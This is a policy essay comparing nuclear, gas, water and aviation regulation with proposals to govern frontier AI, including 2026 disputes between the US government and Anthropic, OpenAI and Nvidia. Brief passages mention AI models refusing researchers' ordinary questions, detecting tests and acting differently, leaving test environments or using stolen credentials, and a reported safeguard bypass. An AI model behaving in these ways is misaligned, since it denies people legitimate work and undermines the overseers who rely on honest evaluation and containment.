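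Chief executives must then attend a meeting with their peers about INPO's evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, chief executive of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his nuclear plant but knew less about two of his coal-fired units. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which probably makes staff more candid but prevents the public from checking the reports.

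Financial pressure adds to the embarrassment. In slides for CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, former INPO head James Ellis listed INPO's numerical grades and their effect on insurance rates among the reasons the organisation works. The blogger Jack Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

He also argues that federal law had made the companies insure one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all the reactors must contribute if an accident at one costs more than its private insurance covers. The sums were modest at first. When Dubin and Rothwell (1987) studied the Act in *Preparing for the Improbable*, the total was about $660 million, with roughly $160 million from insurers and up to $5 million for each of about 100 reactors. Fear of a public backlash must have mattered more to the companies than a $5 million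 bill, since another meltdown could have closed all their plants.

INPO's own contribution is hard to isolate because the NRC became stricter at the same time and no American utility stayed outside INPO as a comparison. Camacho mentions 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns. INPO's failure at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania may be more informative. It had criticised the plant for years without getting the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix it. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left. The reactors stayed closed for about two years. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell write that the NRC shut several plants for years during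 this period because it considered them unsafe. INPO's peer pressure worked much better once the government had shown that it would close a plant.

INPO is now having trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Some of the companies said it was too early to commit, and a former NRC official said that start-ups question any expense that does not directly help them make money. Nieh has justified fewer inspections partly by pointing to the industry's own safety culture, which the newcomers have not yet developed.

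### PG&E collected the money first

On September 9, 2010, a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) traced the rupture to a badly welded section that PG&E had installed in 1956. A pressure test would probably have exposed the fault, but state and federal regulators had exempted existing pipelines from testing.

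The California Public Utilities Commission, which sets PG&E's prices and inspects its pipes, had also failed to notice that the company's safety programme was inadequate. The NTSB's chairman said that PG&E had "exploited weaknesses in a lax system of oversight" and that regulators had placed "a blind trust" in the companies, according to NBC San Diego's *NTSB Faults PG&E for San Bruno*. PG&E took 95 minutes to cut off the gas feeding the fire. The commission's *Presiding Officer's Decision* (2014) found 32 violations, many of which lasted years.

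PG&E had money for pipelines. In 2007 it received approval to spend $5 million of its customers' money on replacing a high-risk section of the same pipeline, north of the explosion site. It never did the work, and in 2010 it asked for another $5 million to do it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds for safety went to utility execs' pay instead, PUC president says* (2015). The commission's new president told legislators that PG&E had in some cases used safety money for executive pay. PG&E replied that it had spent more on gas safety than regulators provided for, even before the explosion.

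An auditor working for the commission's safety staff and an expert hired by PG&E examined the accounts and reached opposite conclusions about spending. Harpster (2012), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster*, sets out both sets of figures for the gas transmission business:

| | Auditor | PG&E's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Operating spending, against the amount in prices, 1997–2010 | $40 million under | $19 million over |
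| Capital spending, against the amount in prices, 1997–2010 | $117 million under | $262 million over |
| Average return on equity, 1999–2010 | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Revenue beyond what the permitted return required, 1999–2010 | $435 million | $479.5 million |

Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* defends the expert's finding that PG&E spent at least what the commission had authorised. But $22 million of the operating spending he counted was for responding to the explosion, and the two sides agree that the business earned well above its permitted return of about 11%. Even on the auditor's figures, the shortfalls were only about 4% of operating spending and 7% of capital spending. More money alone might not have led PG&E to find the defective weld, because nobody was testing it.

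The auditor's numbers also conflict with the simple Averch-Johnson prediction. By his calculation, PG&E's 2010 prices were based on about $185 million more in pipes and equipment than it had. At a 9% return, customers would have paid almost $17 million that year for the use of assets that did not exist. A utility gains by building too much only if the regulator bases prices on what it has built rather than what it said it would build.

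The commission's remedy took account of this. Its $1.6 billion penalty in 2015 included $850 million for safety improvements, and PG&E could not earn a profit on most of them, according to Electricity Forum's *CPUC penalizes PG&E $1.6 billion for pipeline violations*. By then prosecutors were investigating improper contacts between PG&E and senior regulators, the sort of closeness George Stigler's theory would predict.

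The penalty and a criminal conviction over San Bruno did not prevent a worse disaster. On November 8, 2018, while PG&E was on probation, a worn hook, about a century old, broke on one of its power lines. The resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Local prosecutors found that PG&E had made its inspections less frequent and less thorough over the years. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and paid a fine of about $3.5 million, but no executive went to prison. Damage claims were far larger than the fine and helped push PG&E into bankruptcy.

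PG&E then proposed to bury 10,000 miles of power lines, at roughly $3 million a mile. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, argued that insulating the wires would cost about $800,000 a mile and protect far more places for the same money. At a 9% return, PG&E would earn $270,000 in the first year on each buried mile and $72,000 on each insulated one. Burying lines prevents more fires per mile, so the more expensive option isn't necessarily wrong, but PG&E has a financial reason to prefer it.

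### England's water companies

England privatised its water companies in 1989 and capped their prices, and the regulator Ofwat resets the cap every five years. Parts of the record are good. Leakage has fallen by about a third since the mid-1990s, and drinking water passes more than 99.9% of its tests. A separate regulator, the Drinking Water Inspectorate, sets the testing rules and can prosecute, so price control probably explains little of the water's quality.

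The record on sewage is much worse. In 2024 storm overflows released sewage into rivers and the sea for about 3.6 million hours. That figure can't be compared with 1989, because monitors didn't cover all the overflows until the end of 2023. Companies had also taken over much of the testing at their own treatment works. Southern Water used its control of testing to manipulate samples, and in 2021 a court fined it £90 million for thousands of illegal discharges it had hidden for years.

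The price cap gave water companies a reason to postpone work on old sewers. The companies blame Ofwat for keeping bills too low to pay for that work, and both explanations could be true. The companies started without debt, but their owners had them take on more than £60 billion of it. Thames Water came close to collapse, and in 2025 Ofwat fined it £122.7 million over its sewage works and dividends.

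An independent commission under Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, recommended abolishing Ofwat that July. It wanted one regulator for prices, drinking water and pollution, with engineers and supervisors who know each company. The commission thought Ofwat had relied too much on statistical comparisons of costs and too little on examining pipes and treatment works. The government agreed to replace Ofwat, and a white paper in January 2026 proposed a chief engineer and regular checks on the condition of equipment. The reforms would keep price control and add the inspection that price control had not provided.

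A water regulator also has little power to halt a company's operations. It can't shut off Thames Water's supply or sewers, so its strongest measure is to ask a court to appoint an administrator, who keeps the service running. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, could close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant because other power stations replaced its electricity.

### Safe flying without price control

The United States stopped controlling air fares and routes after 1978 but kept licensing aircraft, airlines and pilots. Flying kept getting safer. From February 2009 to January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger. But competition did not guarantee safety. The economist Nancy Rose studied 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits went with more accidents, especially at smaller carriers. Government licences and inspections, investigations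 of every serious accident and confidential reports of near misses all continued after price control ended, and they better explain the long improvement.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed how licensing can fail. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply, causing software that Boeing had added to the MAX to push the nose down repeatedly.

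The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing also made the software more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. Boeing's rush to compete with Airbus made matters worse. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a reason to play down how much had changed.

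After the first MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months later. China grounded the MAX one day after that crash, Europe after two days, and the United States after three. The US grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing around $20 billion. So the power to ground aircraft was effective, but the FAA should have used it after the first crash.

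Dario Amodei has named the aviation regulator as a model for regulating AI. The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that, under such a model, outside evaluators need to see changes that a developer makes after the main review, and their careers should not depend on the developer they are checking.

### Which tools would work for AI?

| Tool | Effect on safety in these industries | What it depends on | Does frontier AI have that? |
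|---|---|---|---|
| Price control | No visible benefit for reactors; paid for work that PG&E did not do | Customers who cannot leave and predictable costs | Mostly no |
| Licensing | Fewer events at reactors with longer reviews; failed on the 737 MAX | A stable design and independent experts | Hardly |
| Inspection | Probably a large benefit for reactors; too weak in gas and sewage | Failures that inspectors can recognise | Partly |
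| Peer review and mutual insurance | Probably useful, but hard to separate from stricter government inspection | Companies that suffer from one another's accidents | Partly |
| Power to stop | Forced change at Peach Bottom and Boeing; came late at Boeing | Other suppliers who can take over | Yes, for now |

Price control therefore has the weakest evidence of improving safety, and it would also be the hardest to apply. Most of its safety value comes from paying for precautions, and San Bruno suggests that a regulator has to check the work as well as the budget.

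The lack of a local monopoly in AI is partly an advantage, because a government could suspend one model without cutting off an essential service. Customers could switch to a competitor's model within a day, as passengers can fly on other aircraft when one type is grounded. Switching will become harder if hospitals and banks build their systems around a single developer.

Monopoly made it easier for companies to help one another. When the utilities founded INPO, most of them sold electricity in separate territories and had little to lose by lending staff to inspect another company's reactor. AI laboratories compete for the same customers and guard their methods. But INPO kept its members after half of the reactors had moved into competitive markets, so competition does not necessarily rule out such a body. A newcomer with no reputation to protect may be a harder problem than competition.

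Stable technology is the condition that AI most clearly lacks. Developers have replaced their leading models many times since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and an 82-month licence review that began then would not end until September 2029. A licence for AI would have to cover the company and its methods as well as each model, and inspections would have to continue after release.

Failure is also harder to measure in AI than in nuclear plants, because frontier models can detect a test and behave differently. Some failures can still be counted, such as an agent leaving its test environment or using stolen credentials. Nuclear regulators defined minor events the same way for every plant and required owners to report them, so they could collect data without waiting for a series of meltdowns. A similar record could be started for AI now, but the Illinois law leaves out many escapes in which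 nobody gets hurt, which are the cases the record would need most.

Expertise is scarcer in AI than it was in nuclear power, where INPO could borrow experienced operators from dozens of plants. Only a few companies have trained a frontier model, and they pay far more than a government agency can. A regulator could also borrow their staff, but the FAA's experience with Boeing's employees shows the risk of delegating too much to them.

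A regulator's other duties also matter. Congress created the NRC in the 1970s so that the agency promoting nuclear power would not also regulate it, and the FAA had a duty to promote aviation until 1996. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to stop a model to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department is responsible for promoting American business.

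## Would government control be abused?

A Secretary of Commerce with the power to stop AI models could use it to help a friend's company, since holding up a competitor's model for a month could drive customers to the friend. The Secretary could also threaten a developer whose chatbot gave unwelcome answers about the President, or one that refused to let the army use its models in ways its engineers considered unsafe. A government that controls a chatbot can mislead people just as a private owner can, and it also has police and prosecutors.

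The official might never have to sign an order. Suppose a new model earns $50 million a day. An official privately asks the developer to delay it for two weeks and hints at a 45-day order, which the FRONTIER Act would allow:

- cost of agreeing: 14 × $50 million = $700 million
- cost of refusing, if the order follows: 45 × $50 million = $2.25 billion

The company loses less by agreeing if it thinks the chance of an order is above 31% (700 ÷ 2,250), even if it is certain a judge would eventually overturn the order. If it agreed, the public would see only a postponed launch.

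### Eighteen days in June

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. The administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

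Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the letter did not explain the danger in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that involved asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, says the warning reportedly came from Amazon and made the White House worry about Chinese access. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from inventing a problem.

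Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restriction in a June 30 letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then, two White House offices had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", starting with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026).

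OpenAI scheduled the wider release for July 9. A White House official then denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need permission (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). If that is right, the government had made no decision that OpenAI could appeal.

The two interventions seem motivated more by alarm about hacking than by revenge. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration and still had to wait. A source also told Axios that the government was worried about any model as capable as Mythos. But Anthropic was suing the administration at the time, and outsiders could not check why it received a sudden order while OpenAI received a request, so they could not rule out that the order was meant as punishment.

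### Presidential regulation

*Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) describes how presidents of both parties increasingly regulate the economy directly. Normally, Congress authorizes an agency to write rules on a subject. In presidential regulation, the President instead relies on powers that Congress gave him personally, often in very broad terms, or on his constitutional authority over foreign affairs, national security and emergencies.

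Law professors Meyer and Sitaraman find this less transparent and accountable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. The President is not subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally makes agencies publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain the final version. Judges also defer to him more than to an agency, and Congress never has to vote on the policy. Meyer and Sitaraman expect the practice to spread, partly because Congress is deadlocked and partly because the Supreme Court has made ambitious agency rules harder to defend.

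They also call presidential regulation less stable than legislation. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring AI developers to report on their most powerful models, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. If the requirement had been a statute, Congress would have had to pass a new law to repeal it.

Voters could not have known much about an 18-day restriction with no detailed public explanation, so they had little basis for judging it. This weakens the possible defense that the President, unlike agency staff, is elected.

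Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the idea to both June interventions. It fits the Anthropic case imperfectly, because a department issued the order under an export control statute. This made little practical difference, since that statute exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on court review.

### The Pentagon's terms

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and kills targets without human control. In autumn 2025, the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that surveillance law did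 not account for what AI makes possible.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

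Dario Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Four days after that, he formally found that Anthropic was a risk. The next morning, the under secretary whose memo had justified the finding emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

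The department had a serious argument that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight, and that a company that reserves control over some lawful uses leaves commanders unsure whether a tool will work. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. The argument is a good reason for the department to buy from another company, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch, but it does not justify barring a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll.

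### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still have won by proving that it would have imposed the same punishment even if Anthropic had said nothing.

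Lin found that the government had not proved this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company a top secret clearance. Officials began to call it untrustworthy only after the argument became public, and the supporting memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could secretly access models the military was already using. Lin added that the statute concerned sabotage by an "adversary" and did not let Hegseth ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

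On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. The judges agreed that Anthropic's speech was protected, but found "no causal connection" between that speech and the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought Hegseth was reacting to the failed negotiations. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, and the majority held that this does not require bad intent.

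Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority also resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had considered what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

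The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" during the hearing in May (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, contractors are no longer banned from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but the department can keep the company's products out of its contracts.

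The courts disagree about whether Hegseth punished Anthropic for what it said or for the terms it refused. Either way, the government used a national security power against a developer that would not drop two safety restrictions. This is the strongest evidence that officials would use control over AI to demand uses a developer considers unsafe.

Anthropic did not give in to the pressure. But more than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it, and it feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. A smaller developer might have agreed to Hegseth's terms before the deadline.

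### Nvidia's board and ABC's comedian

A president can also pressure a company without using legal power. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, after acknowledging an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board was reportedly preparing to remove him. On November 17 it said it did not intend to bring him back. Six days later it reinstated him, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to do so, according to Lau and colleagues.

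Nvidia needs the Commerce Department's permission to sell advanced chips in China. By May, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. No public evidence shows that Trump mentioned export licences to the directors, and they may have wanted Huang back for business reasons, since Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after he left. But a director who takes a call from the President knows that his administration can refuse the company export licences. Five Democratic senators said that Americans "deserve to know why the president intervened".

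The episode is also relevant to control inside companies. Nvidia has no controlling owner, so its board was able to remove the chief executive, a power that critics of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk wish the boards of those men's companies had. The President then helped to reverse the removal.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, is a closer parallel to government power over what a platform shows. In September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks that the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel had made after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr told a podcaster, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," and said there would be more work for the FCC if the companies did not act.

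Within hours, Nexstar, which owns many ABC stations, dropped Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it. Nexstar needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion purchase of another broadcaster, but denied that the FCC had influenced its decision. Carr denied threatening anyone's licence, though even the Republican senator Ted Cruz compared his words to a mobster's. After a public outcry, ABC brought the show back six days after suspending it.

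### Where persuasion becomes coercion

American officials may criticise a company and try to change its mind, but they may not threaten it to suppress speech they dislike. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of telling the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped working with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

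Carr's remarks meet most of these tests. He had power over the stations, spoke of a "hard way" and mentioned consequences. The request to OpenAI is harder to classify. The two White House offices asked politely and did not regulate OpenAI, but Altman also discussed the release with Lutnick, whose department had issued the order against Anthropic 12 days earlier. It is also unclear whether releasing a model counts as speech.

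*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how difficult it is for anyone but the pressured company to sue. Two states and five social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pushed platforms to remove posts about covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by six votes to three without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. The users had not shown that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals, or that such pressure would probably lead to the removal of their posts again.

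ABC's viewers and ChatGPT's customers would face the same problem. ABC or OpenAI would have a much better case, but a company that expects to need an official's goodwill later has good reason not to sue. Even a plaintiff who wins may get little. In 2025 a lower court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### Do weak laws invite pressure?

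People who want a statutory power to stop AI models can argue that officials already exercise such power without rules for its use. Ramzanali and Lenhart blame the lack of legislation for June's improvised restrictions. According to Hiru News, a source told CNN that OpenAI had agreed to limit GPT-5.6 during a "strange moment" without real federal regulation. On the day it received its order, Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts.

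The California case supports this argument. The statute defined a supply chain risk and required a written finding, consultation and a search for less intrusive measures, so Judge Lin could compare what Hegseth did with what Congress had allowed. A judge reviewing a phone call to OpenAI would have no such standard.

But a statute helps only if courts enforce it, and its details matter more than whether it exists. The Defense Department also skipped procedures that the second law required, and the appeals court excused this as harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The detailed statute that has governed the FCC since 1934 forbids it to censor broadcasts, but Carr could still pressure ABC because the statute also gives the FCC power over licences and mergers. A formal power to stop AI models could likewise make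 an official's informal requests more persuasive.

### Testing the safeguards on the FRONTIER Act

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes several limits on the Secretary of Commerce's emergency power.

| Safeguard | What the bill provides | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Each order states its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and goes to Congress | An official can give a safety reason for a political decision |
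| Narrow trigger | A material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | The risk may be "impending", with no set deadline |
| Time limits | 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, which the Secretary can renew on a fresh finding | A developer can lose its lead in less time |
| Independent commissioners | None | The President can dismiss the Secretary |
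| Court review | Available for final orders, and earlier only on constitutional grounds | Most of the damage may come first |
| Separation of safety and content powers | The trigger covers weapons, serious crimes and loss of control | Other officials keep their own means of pressure |

Had the bill been law in June, Lutnick would have had to tell Anthropic what the danger was and what would end the order. At a hearing, he would have had to justify the order, rather than Anthropic having to prove its models safe. But the episode lasted only 18 days, so it could have ended before the 30-day deadline for that hearing, without any judge considering whether the technical evidence was good enough.

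Officials can hide retaliation behind a written reason. Lin could infer it partly because Trump and Hegseth had posted their anger online and the memo included complaints about the press. A more careful official would write only about software vulnerabilities. Judges and Congress therefore need to see the technical evidence as well as the stated reason, in private if it is sensitive.

The trigger is reasonably narrow. On Anthropic's account, a method that exposed a few minor flaws would not come close to meeting it, though officials may have known more than they told the company. A trigger can also be too narrow. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers. It set the standard for blocking a model so high that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

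Shorter time limits would weaken threats as well as orders. If a provisional order could last only ten days, the developer in the earlier example would lose at most $500 million by refusing the official's request and $700 million by complying, so it would have reason to refuse. But ten days may be too short to examine a model that really is dangerous. A better compromise might be to keep the 45-day limit but let a judge review the evidence within the first week.

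A commission with members from both parties would make it harder for one person to issue an order for political reasons. It might not stop informal threats, since Carr spoke on a podcast without an FCC vote. Anna Gomez, a Democratic commissioner, could only object publicly. Fixed terms may not protect commissioners either. In 2025 Trump fired the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Supreme Court let him keep one of the trade commissioners out of office while it considered her case.

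Under the bill, a chatbot's opinions could not justify an emergency order. This separation is clearer than in Europe, where the European Commission can both withdraw an AI model and fine a platform over how it handles risks to public debate. But the Secretary would still control export licences for chips. The bill would probably not have covered the request to OpenAI, because the company agreed to it. It would also have done nothing about Hegseth's designation, Trump's calls to Nvidia's directors or Carr's remarks.

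The bill also leaves a gap when the government is the one using AI. The U.S. House of Representatives text excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The Secretary therefore could not use an emergency order to stop the Pentagon from lawfully putting a model in a weapon, even if the developer considered the model unreliable. The emergency procedure also would not protect a developer that refused to supply the model.
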